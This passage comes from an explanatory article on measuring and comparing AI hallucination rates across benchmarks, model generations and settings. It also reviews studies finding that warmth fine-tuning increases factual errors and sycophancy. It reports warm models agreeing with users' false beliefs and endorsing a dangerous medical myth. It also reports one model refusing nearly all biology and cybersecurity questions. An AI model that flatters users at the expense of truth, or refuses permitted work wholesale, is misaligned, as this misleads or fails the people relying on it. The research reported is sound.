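Here n is the number of items that the rate covers. If testers kept drawing new sets of questions of the same kind, the true rate would be within the margin of the measured one about 95% of the time. For a measured rate of 25%, the margins are:

| Questions | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 |
| 500 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 4,326 | 1.3 |

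Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. SimpleQA has 4,326, and *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) lists low run-to-run variation as one benefit of that size.

It is easy to calculate a hallucination rate's margin of error from the wrong number of questions. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, but Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of about 57% covers only the roughly 630 that it didn't answer correctly, so the margin is about 3.9 points. The model got about 12% of all the questions wrong, and that figure has a margin of 1.2 points.

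The formula also gives too small a margin when errors come in groups. A test of 100 biographies with 30 claims each has 3,000 claims. But if most of the errors are in a few biographies of obscure people, the result is little more certain than one from 100 separate items. Testers can allow for this by counting each biography as one item when they calculate the margin.

Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of the uncertainty. Suppose model C gets 125 out of 500 questions wrong, or 25%, and model D gets 110 wrong, or 22%. If they answered different questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5.3 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. One set of questions might also have been harder.

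Now suppose C and D answered the same questions. Both got the same 100 wrong, C alone missed another 25, and D alone missed another 10. The models' results differ only on these 35 questions, and a split as uneven as 25 to 10 would be unlikely if the models were equally good. The margin of error for the difference falls to about 2.3 points, so D is probably better on questions of this kind.

This kind of comparison requires the share of all questions that each model got wrong. AA-Omniscience's hallucination rates are unsuitable because each model's rate is calculated on a different set of questions.

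A margin of error accounts only for chance in the choice of questions. If a grader wrongly flags 10% of sound answers, testing the model on a million questions would shrink the margin, but the measured hallucination rate would still be wrong.

### Asking the same question again

Many tests ask a model each question only once. A model that gets 25% wrong may always fail on the same quarter of the questions, or it may have a one-in-four chance of failing on any of them. Asking again and comparing the answers would expose many of the errors in the second case but none in the first.

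In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of whether models get easy questions right every time (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions, and more than half of the prompts include an image. In one of these, the model has to count how many coffee mugs at the front of the picture aren't steaming.

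In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) says that the four prompts in a family differ in wording, objects or layout but follow the same logic. A model passes a family only if it gets 16 answers right, four for each prompt. The models had no web search and couldn't run code.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when they needed only one correct answer in several tries. But when every answer had to be right, they passed only 85.8% of the families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Faisal reports 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

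Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers right in a row about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It did so much more often than that, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of task families.

The exam's easy questions aren't typical, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd. Astra is therefore probably more than 92.4% reliable on the easy questions people ordinarily ask. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the score of any of the five best models, so the questions weren't trivial for people either. At least three of four raters got each original question right, which is a useful check on the answer key.

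Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the researchers calculated the uncertainty by redrawing whole families at random 10,000 times. This accounts for the similarity of the four prompts in each family. With only 136 families, the margin for Astra's score could be as much as 4.5 points, so a small lead on this leaderboard may be due to chance.

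Humanity's First Exam doesn't produce a hallucination rate, because about 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, such as miscounting objects, and only a correct answer earns credit. But the same design would work for factual questions. A tester could ask for each fact several times in different wordings, then report the share of facts the model got right every time, some of the time and never.

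### Tests run by companies with a stake in the result

Google develops Gemini and runs Humanity's First Exam and the FACTS tests. OpenAI created SimpleQA, and Vectara sells software for detecting hallucinations. A company can favour its own products without falsifying anything, by choosing questions, settings or a grader that suit them.

OpenAI's models took the first two places on Google's exam and Gemini 4 Neon came third, as Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. It is reassuring that Google published a result in which its own models didn't win, but the exam could still be biased, perhaps in OpenAI's favour. Of the five models whose mistakes decided which questions to keep, two were from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, so the exam may have more questions that are hard for Gemini and Claude models.

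Google has published 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private. This stops other companies from training on most of the exam, but Google has all the questions and answers. If a future Gemini model did much better against its rivals on the private prompts than on the public ones, outsiders would have reason to be suspicious. But the 112 public prompts amount to only 28 families, too few to reveal a small advantage.

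Nine of the 16 researchers behind FaithBench worked at Vectara, yet the paper reports poor results for Vectara's own grader. That makes the paper more credible, although a company that sells detection tools can also benefit from evidence that existing tools are inadequate. More importantly, the researchers published their data, so anyone can check the labels or test another grader.

Using graders from more than one company also helps. FACTS Grounding uses one from Google and one from OpenAI, though models from other companies could still be at a disadvantage. Google could test for this by adding a grader from a third company and checking whether the ranking changes.

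## Comparing one model generation with the next

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, that hallucinated more than an older one, o1. OpenAI's system card for the new models gave these results on PersonQA, its closed-book test of facts about people:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

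OpenAI attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, and therefore more true and more false ones. It added that it needed more research to understand the cause. It expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

The figures fit the explanation for o3. If both columns are shares of all the questions, as they appear to be, o1 left 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 only 8%. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones, so most of the additional answers were wrong.

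The error rate also rises from o1 to o3 on AA-Omniscience, which has different questions and a different grader from PersonQA. On the March 2026 leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues, o1 got 45% of all questions wrong, o3 54% and o4-mini 60%, the same order as on PersonQA.

The comparison is less fair to o4-mini, whose real predecessor was another small model, o3-mini. OpenAI had reported a hallucination rate of about 15% for o3-mini on PersonQA, far below o4-mini's 48%, but on AA-Omniscience o3-mini got 62% of the questions wrong, slightly more than o4-mini.

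### Results since November 2025

The next table compares OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models on the first version of AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis used until October 2026. The words in brackets are reasoning effort settings, which control how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The last column is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly (100% minus the accuracy).

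| Model | Date of result | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Mar 2026 | 41% | 82% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | Mar 2026 | 38% | 51% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | Mar 2026 | 44% | 80% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Sep 2026 | at most 59% | 92% | at least 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | Sep 2026 | at most 63% | 51% | at least 19% |
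| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | Mar 2026 | 56% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mar 2026 | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | about 48% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Mar 2026 | 46% | 60% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | Mar 2026 | 46% | 61% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | Sep 2026 | 65% | 64% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | Aug 2026 | 61% | 62% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Sep 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% |

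Some figures in the rows for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are limits rather than exact values. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports both models' hallucination rates and an accuracy for Astra 4 points above Sol's. At the max setting, Astra didn't have one of the three highest net scores on the September leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues, so its net score was at most 43. Given its hallucination rate of 51%, it therefore answered no more than 63% of the questions correctly.

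Newer models get fewer questions wrong, though not with every release. The best models of September 2026 were wrong on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the questions, compared with half for GPT-5. The hallucination rate has no such trend. OpenAI's fell, rose and fell again, and Anthropic's rose from about 48% to 73% while accuracy nearly doubled.

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of the two measures moving in opposite directions. In April, Jackson and colleagues listed it with an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, so it got 37% of the questions wrong. Its accuracy was about 16 points higher than GPT-5's, and its share of wrong answers was 12 points lower. But its hallucination rate rose to 86%, from 82% for GPT-5, because that rate counts only the questions a model did not answer correctly. GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 37 of the 43 in every hundred that it did not get right.

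### Knowing more or guessing less

A new model can give fewer wrong answers because it knows more or because it declines more often when it doesn't know. Applying the old model's hallucination rate to the new model's accuracy separates the two effects. If GPT-5.5 had guessed as readily as GPT-5, it would have been wrong on 82% of the 43% of questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 35% of all questions. It was actually wrong on 37%. Better knowledge therefore cut wrong answers by about 14 percentage points, and more guessing raised them by about 2.

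Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost exactly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, but its share of wrong answers was 22%, down from 40%, because it declined to answer far more often. GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than Sol and had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from Sol's 92%, so it must have given over 40% fewer wrong answers.

Anthropic's newer models have tended to guess more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, 14 points higher than Opus 4.8's, because it answers more often when it is uncertain. Its net score still rose by 7 points, so the additional correct answers outnumbered the additional wrong ones.

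Claude Fable 5.1 guessed more than Fable 5 but gained nothing in net score. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it attempted 93.4% of the questions and answered 67.2% correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. It gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per hundred questions. On this evidence, Fable 5 is the better choice for users who think a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, even though Fable 5.1 is more accurate.

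### The newest models and the revised test

Since October 2026, AA-Omniscience results have come from version 1.1, which has a different set of questions. Claude Fable 5.2, run at different effort settings, has the three highest net scores on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and the lowest of the three is 64. Every other model therefore scored 64 or less, which limits how many questions it can have answered correctly at a given hallucination rate.

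| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 57% | 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | at most 78% | 59% | at least 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | at most 76% | 50% | at least 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | at most 68% | 11% | 3% to 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | at most 66% | 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 66% | 4% | 1% to 4% |

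Artificial Analysis published the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and those for Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort in October.

The hallucination rate fell from 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, which is too large a drop to be mainly due to the new questions. Argon very rarely gives a wrong answer, but it left about a third of the questions or more without a full answer, compared with roughly 9% for Fable 5.2. A hospital might well choose Argon because it is so rarely wrong, but someone who checks every answer anyway would probably get more out of Fable 5.2.

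GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51% on the old questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 59% on the new ones. The eight-point difference could come from the model, the questions or both, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's update made hallucination worse. Changing the test can move a rate by much more than that, as it did on Vectara's leaderboard.

The rise in accuracy from 67% for Fable 5.1 to 79% for Fable 5.2 is better evidence of progress, since most models scored lower on the new questions than on the old ones. The size of the improvement is uncertain, though, because the new version of the test also corrected some faulty questions, which would help strong models most.

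When two models have been tested on different versions of a benchmark, they can be compared by running the older model on the new questions. Artificial Analysis has done this for many models, and its leaderboard charts their net scores on both versions. If the older model scores 10 points lower on the new version than on the old one, a newer model that scores only 5 points below the older model's original score has probably improved, since it leads by 5 points on the same questions.

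### When an unchanged model gets a new score

A model's results can also change while the questions stay the same. The table shows results for four models at two dates each, all on the first version of the test.

| Model | Dates | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025, Mar 2026 | 39% → 41% | 81% → 82% | 49% → 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | early 2026, Mar 2026 | 54% → 56% | 88% → 91% | 40% → 40% |
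| Claude Opus 4.5 | early 2026, Mar 2026 | 43% → 46% | 58% → 60% | 33% → 32% |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | Jun 2026, Sep 2026 | 61% → 65% | 55% → 64% | 21% → 22% |

The early 2026 figures are from VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. For Fable 5 in June, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gives a hallucination rate of 55%, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a net score of 40. Together, these two figures imply an accuracy of 61%.

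Chance is unlikely to explain the rise of about 3 points in Fable 5's net score. When Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models, the standard deviation of each model's net score was below 0.005, or half a point if they measured it on a scale from −1 to 1.

A change of grader is a better explanation. Artificial Analysis replaced the grader model twice in 2026, once in the first half of the year, after Google withdrew the old one, and again in August. If a new grader accepts as correct some answers that the old one labelled partially correct, accuracy rises. The hallucination rate also rises, because its denominator shrinks while the number of wrong answers stays the same. All four models show this pattern, and their share of wrong answers changes by no more than about a percentage point.

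The effect is large enough to mislead someone who compares Fable 5.1's rate of 73% with the 55% from Fable 5's launch. They would find a rise of 18 points, but the rise is 9 points when both results are from September. The share of wrong answers among all questions is safer to follow over time, at least on this test, because it has barely moved when the grader changed. It could still shift if a future grader were stricter about what counts as wrong.

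### Reasoning effort

Most current models have several effort settings, and the choice can matter as much as the choice of model. These results are from the March 2026 leaderboard:

| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | no reasoning | 29% | 90% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | high | 38% | 51% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | no reasoning | 29% | 61% | 43% |
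| GPT-5.2 | medium | 38% | 61% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | xhigh | 44% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no reasoning | 45% | 76% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | max | 46% | 61% | 33% |

Whether GPT-5.2 gives more wrong answers than GPT-5.1 depends on the reasoning settings compared. GPT-5.2 gave far fewer when both models ran without reasoning, but far more when it ran at xhigh effort and GPT-5.1 at high. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 was as accurate as GPT-5.1 at high, but got 38% of the questions wrong, compared with 32% for GPT-5.1. The setting therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap in the generation table.

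Switching reasoning on reduced wrong answers for all three models, but turning it up further had mixed effects. GPT-5.2 gained 6 points of accuracy from medium to xhigh, but its wrong answers also rose by 7 points. GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate rose from 42% at medium to 54% at high, and Gemini 4 Carbon's from 4% to 11%. This may be because a model that works on a question for longer is more likely to arrive at something that looks like an answer, and so declines less often.

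No single setting suits every comparison. Matching settings by name is unreliable, because "high" may not mean the same amount of work in two generations. A buyer should compare the settings that staff will use, which for most people are the defaults. A researcher who wants to know what a model can do could run every setting and report all the results.

### Search and prompts

AA-Omniscience gives models no tools, but many chatbots now search the web, and a company may add or improve search when it releases a new model. On HalluHard, search alone halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate. Comparing last year's chatbot without search to this year's with search could therefore show a large improvement that comes entirely from search.

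That is still a fair comparison of two products, and for many users it is the one that matters. But a business that connects a model to its own documents, with no web access, wouldn't get the benefit, so it should test both models on those documents.

The wording of the prompt has effects of similar size. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers when it was told to guess if unsure. Results from two generations are comparable only if both models received the same instructions, including any system prompt.

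Using the same prompt for both models can still favour one generation. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction that it is better to decline than to answer wrongly, and a newer model may score better because it follows that instruction more closely. If so, its advantage could shrink or disappear for users who don't give the instruction. Running both models with and without the instruction would show how much of the improvement depends on it.

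### Answers that come from another model

Anthropic's Fable models have safeguards that pass some requests to a different model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions instead, so the published score for Fable 5 combines the results of two models. Fable 5.1 could fall back on either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, and these fallback models produced about 4% of the output across Artificial Analysis's whole Intelligence Index.

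*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that another testing company, Vals AI, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The choice of scoring method matters more than one might expect on a test of hallucination.

Suppose a new model handles 910 of 1,000 questions itself, getting 570 right and 190 wrong and declining 150. An older model handles the other 90, getting 45 right and 25 wrong and declining 20. Together they have 615 right answers and 215 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 61.5% and a hallucination rate of 56%. If the tester instead counts the 90 questions as declined, accuracy falls to 57% and the hallucination rate to 44%. The new model would seem less knowledgeable but much more cautious, though its own answers are the same.

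Blended scores are the better guide for customers who will use the model with fallback switched on, provided their questions trigger it about as often as the test questions do. Artificial Analysis found that most fallbacks occurred on scientific questions, and Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions in biology and cybersecurity. A biology laboratory that upgraded to Fable 5 might therefore have got most of its answers from Opus 4.8.

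### Which models to pair

A model that replaces another at the top of a leaderboard isn't always its successor. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, and Artificial Analysis suspected that it was larger than earlier public Anthropic models, since larger open models tend to be more accurate on this test. The like-for-like successor to Opus 4.8 was Opus 5. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra had a lower hallucination rate than Sol but launched at 2.5 times the price per token. Because it used fewer tokens, it cost only about 60% more per task at max effort.

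The choice of questions can also favour newer models, as in OpenAI's test on conversations with reported errors. Jackson and colleagues chose the original AA-Omniscience questions partly based on how models available in 2025 performed, so later models would do somewhat better even if they were no more reliable in general.

Newer models have also trained on more recent text. This had little effect on the original AA-Omniscience, since fewer than 2% of its questions were about facts first available in 2025. More recent training could matter a great deal on a test about current events, or on a company's own questions about recent laws and products. If an older model does badly only on recent facts, giving it web search may be cheaper than replacing it.

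### Errors on the leaderboard itself

The highlights at the top of the March 2026 leaderboard page gave Claude 4.1 Opus the lowest hallucination rate, at 0%. Its rate at launch had been about 48%. The detailed data on the same page had no entry for this model, and the lowest rate there was 25%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The 0% was almost certainly a missing value displayed as zero.

Readers can often catch such errors with arithmetic. A model with 36% accuracy and no hallucinations would have a net score of 36, but the highest net score on the page was 33. The same check works on news reports. Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which can't both be shares of all questions because they add up to more than 100%.

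### A checklist for a fair comparison

Anyone with access to both models can avoid most of these problems by running the comparison from scratch. Readers who rely on published results can check for the same problems to decide whether two figures are comparable.

1. Decide which two models to compare. For an upgrade, that means the one in use now and the one that would replace it, at prices the buyer would accept.
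2. Give both models the same questions, from the same version of the test. If the test has changed, run the older model again.
3. Use the same grader for both, and keep the raw replies. Developers retire old models, but anyone who has saved the replies can still mark them again with a new grader.
4. Record the exact model version, the effort setting and the date. If possible, test at least two effort settings for each model.
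5. Use the same prompt, and make sure that both models can search the web or that neither can.
6. Count how many answers came from a fallback model, and calculate the results with and without them.
7. Report correct, partially correct, wrong and declined answers as shares of all questions. Every other measure can be calculated from these four.
8. Look at the questions on which the two models differ, and check that the gap is larger than the margin of error. Reading these answers also shows whether the new model's mistakes are more or less serious than the old one's.

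If the new model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, it is better on that kind of question. If it gives more of both, as Fable 5.1 did compared with Fable 5, someone has to decide how many additional right answers are worth one more wrong one.

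## Whether a warmer style makes a model less accurate

Developers increasingly train models to sound friendly, often assuming that this doesn't affect accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested that assumption at the Oxford Internet Institute by retraining five models to sound warmer, and all five made more factual errors afterwards (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, 2026). Later experiments give some reason to doubt that warmth caused the whole increase.

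### Retraining five models

Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as how much a model's wording leads users to infer good intentions, so that the model seems friendly, sociable and trustworthy. They increased warmth by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour.

The examples came from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers sampled 1,617 conversations, spread evenly across factual questions, advice, creative writing, technical help, refusals and other requests. GPT-4o then rewrote all 3,667 replies to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts the same. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals to check that GPT-4o had followed these instructions.

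They trained Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. To confirm that the models had become warmer, they used a program that estimates whether a text is more likely to follow a phrase like "My friend said" or one like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

Each original model and its warm version then answered the same questions, with 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions), and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The researchers reworded the medical questions as if a worried relative were asking them, so a case about a 15-year-old boy might become one about the user's brother. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

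| Test | Increase in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |

After allowing for differences between tests and models, error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test.

Some of the errors could be dangerous. Synthetic Society Lab's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own group, gives the example of the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one replied that it was "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

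### Sad users and false beliefs

People often tell a chatbot more than their question, so the researchers repeated the tests with a sentence or two added about the user's mood, relationship with the chatbot or reasons for asking. The accuracy gap between warm and original models grew from 7.4 points to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

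*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the research, gives results for each model separately. This table shows how many percentage points higher the warm version's error rate was than the original model's, averaged across the four tests.

| Model | Question only | User is sad | User states a false belief | Sad, with a false belief |
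|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

When users expressed sadness, the original models' average error rate rose by less than one percentage point, while the warm versions' rate rose by about 5 points. The two Llama models and Qwen-32b account for that larger increase. For Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, the gap between the warm and original versions was smaller with a sad user than with the question alone, so we can't assume that sadness makes every warm chatbot less accurate.

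The two columns on the right concern sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of the truth. In these tests, a user might ask for the capital of France and add that they think it is London. Sycophancy can make a model agree with this error even when it has the right information and would answer "Paris" without the suggestion. A closed-book test like AA-Omniscience can't detect this because its questions don't include the user's opinion.

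All the models were somewhat sycophantic before the warmth training. In prompts that didn't mention the user's mood, adding a false belief raised the original models' average error rate from about 19% to 24%, and the warm models' from about 25% to 32%.

Across all the contexts, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user stated a false belief. In the same analysis, it was already 7.6 points higher when the user stated no belief, so the false belief added about 3.4 points. Sycophancy therefore accounts for only part of the gap.

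For example, when a user asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, without expressing any doubt, a warm model replied that there were "lots of differing opinions" about them.

### Seven points, thirty points and thirty per cent

The abstract of the *Nature* paper gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, which is higher than the average of 7.4. That range fits only particular models in particular conditions. The preprint from Ibrahim and colleagues has 90 comparisons, covering five models in 18 conditions each. The increase reached 10 points in about a third of them, and nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32b. The largest was 27.5 points, for Qwen-32b with a sad user who stated a false belief. GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models, never reached 10.

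The range of 10 to 30 points therefore describes the worse results. The usual effect of warmth in the experiment was much smaller.

Many news stories changed the claim again. Synthetic Society Lab's *News* lists a Telegraph story describing friendly systems as "up to 30 per cent less accurate". The wording comes from the press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, which also refers to 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes. The University of Oxford's piece of the same title correctly uses percentage points.

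These are three different claims. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong before training:

| Claim about the warm version | Its error rate |
|---|---|
| 30% more mistakes | 26% |
| 30% less accurate | 44% |
| 30 percentage points more errors | 50% |

For questions with nothing added, the five models' average accuracy fell from about 81% to 75%, a relative drop of about 8%, and they made about 36% more mistakes. The *Nature* paper also gives an average relative increase in errors of 60%. That figure is higher because it averages the relative increases on the four tests, and a small rise in errors is a large relative increase on a test where the original models made few.

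### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks.

Most warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The main exception was Llama-8b, which fell 8.6 points on MMLU, and GPT-4o lost about 2 points. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. The training evidently hadn't erased most of what the models could do. But choosing between four options is a different task from writing a friendly reply, so these results can't explain why the free-text answers got worse.

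Reply length could also have mattered, because the warm models' replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and longer replies had slightly fewer errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only slightly, from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The most informative check was "cold" fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher. In 79% of the conditions tested, the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones.

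Since the conversations were the same, the difference between the warm and cold models must come mostly from how the replies were worded. (The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o, because the researchers had to use a gentler training setting for its cold version.) But the original model isn't necessarily a neutral midpoint. In the preprint, cold training raised Llama-70b's accuracy on unaltered questions from 78% to 85%, while warm training lowered it to 74%, so more than half of the gap between the two versions came from the cold one's improvement.

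Finally, instead of fine-tuning the models, the researchers added a system prompt that told them to be warm. Accuracy often fell, but by less than after fine-tuning, and not for every model. Qwen-32b lost 4 points on unaltered questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70b gained 4 points on unaltered questions and was practically unchanged when the user stated a false belief. Most businesses would use an instruction like this to make a chatbot friendlier. They can't assume it will lower accuracy as much as retraining would, or that it won't lower accuracy at all.

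### Warmth or agreement

The results for the cold models show that wording matters, but "warm" and "cold" replies differed in several ways at once. GPT-4o produced the warm rewrites under instructions to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate feelings, and offer reassurance and encouragement. For the cold rewrites, its instructions were to remove all of these and be concise.

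A model could easily learn to agree with people's factual claims from the same examples that teach it to validate their feelings, though the two are different. A good doctor can be kind while telling a patient that a remedy doesn't work. If few of the rewritten replies contained such disagreement, the models may have learned that being friendly means agreeing. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth, and suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

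Refusals complicate the medical results. The researchers left refusals out of the scores on every test except the disinformation one, where a refusal counted as correct. According to the preprint, Llama-70b refused about 4.5% of the medical questions before warmth training and 0.4% afterwards, and Llama-8b's refusal rate fell by a similar amount. Some of the additional errors these two models made after the training may therefore be on questions they had previously refused. This can't explain the results for Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b, which refused more medical questions after the training.

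GPT-4o's marking is another possible weakness. It agreed with one human rater on 90% of a sample of replies and with another on 86%, while the humans agreed with each other on 96%. The sample had 235 replies from these tests, divided among all the models, so it was too small to show whether GPT-4o marked warm replies more harshly than plain ones. If anything, GPT-4o's instructions were lenient, because it had to accept any answer that was partly right.

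A few of the warm models' replies suggest that part of the loss in accuracy may have come from the choice of training conversations and not from the friendly tone. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral-Small apologized for an earlier mix-up, although there had been no earlier exchange. It then named John Swinney, who succeeded the leader who resigned. The model may have learned to apologize this way from long ShareGPT conversations in which ChatGPT really had made a mistake.

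### Training on the same conversations without the warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility directly in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the Oxford training set on a larger scale, with 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, and trained two versions of each of three small models, one on the original replies and one on warm rewrites. The table shows how many percentage points each version's accuracy changed from that of the same model before this training.

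| Test | Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Original replies | −2 | −5 | −14 |
| TriviaQA | Warm replies | −6 | −9 | −5 |
| TruthfulQA | Original replies | −9 | −9 | −3 |
| TruthfulQA | Warm replies | −9 | −6 | −2 |
| MedQA | Original replies | −2 | −3 | −10 |
| MedQA | Warm replies | −3 | −4 | −9 |

Accuracy fell by an average of about 6 points across the nine results with either kind of reply. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the loss comes from a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. ShareGPT contains long, meandering chats, while the tests consist mostly of single questions.

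This seriously challenges the Oxford result, but differences between the experiments could explain why the results conflict. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and all their models had about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Fine-tuning seems to damage small models more easily, as Llama-8b's fall on MMLU suggests. The Oxford researchers trained only their larger models to be cold. Fine-tuning on ShareGPT may well harm small models whatever the tone, while larger ones lose accuracy mainly when the replies are warm.

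Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas the Oxford models wrote their answers freely. A model that has learned to soften bad news has little chance to do so when it only has to pick an option. On TriviaQA, which was open-ended in both experiments, the warm version lost 4 points more than the plain one for two of the three models but 9 points less for DeepSeek-R1, so even this evidence is mixed.

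### Training for warmth without losing accuracy

Shi and colleagues also tried to avoid the mismatch. They collected 4,803 training examples from ten sources that resembled the tests and had GPT-4o answer them warmly. After this training, the three models stayed within 3 points of their original scores on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and within 2 on MedQA.

The models appeared to lose almost no accuracy, but they may not have become much warmer. On CounselBench, a test of replies to mental-health questions, Llama's empathy score rose by only 0.14, compared with 0.81 after warm training on ShareGPT. Qwen3's score fell. The researchers also built other graders, which rated most of the warm versions as more empathetic than the originals, so the training had some effect, but perhaps a smaller one than in the Oxford study.

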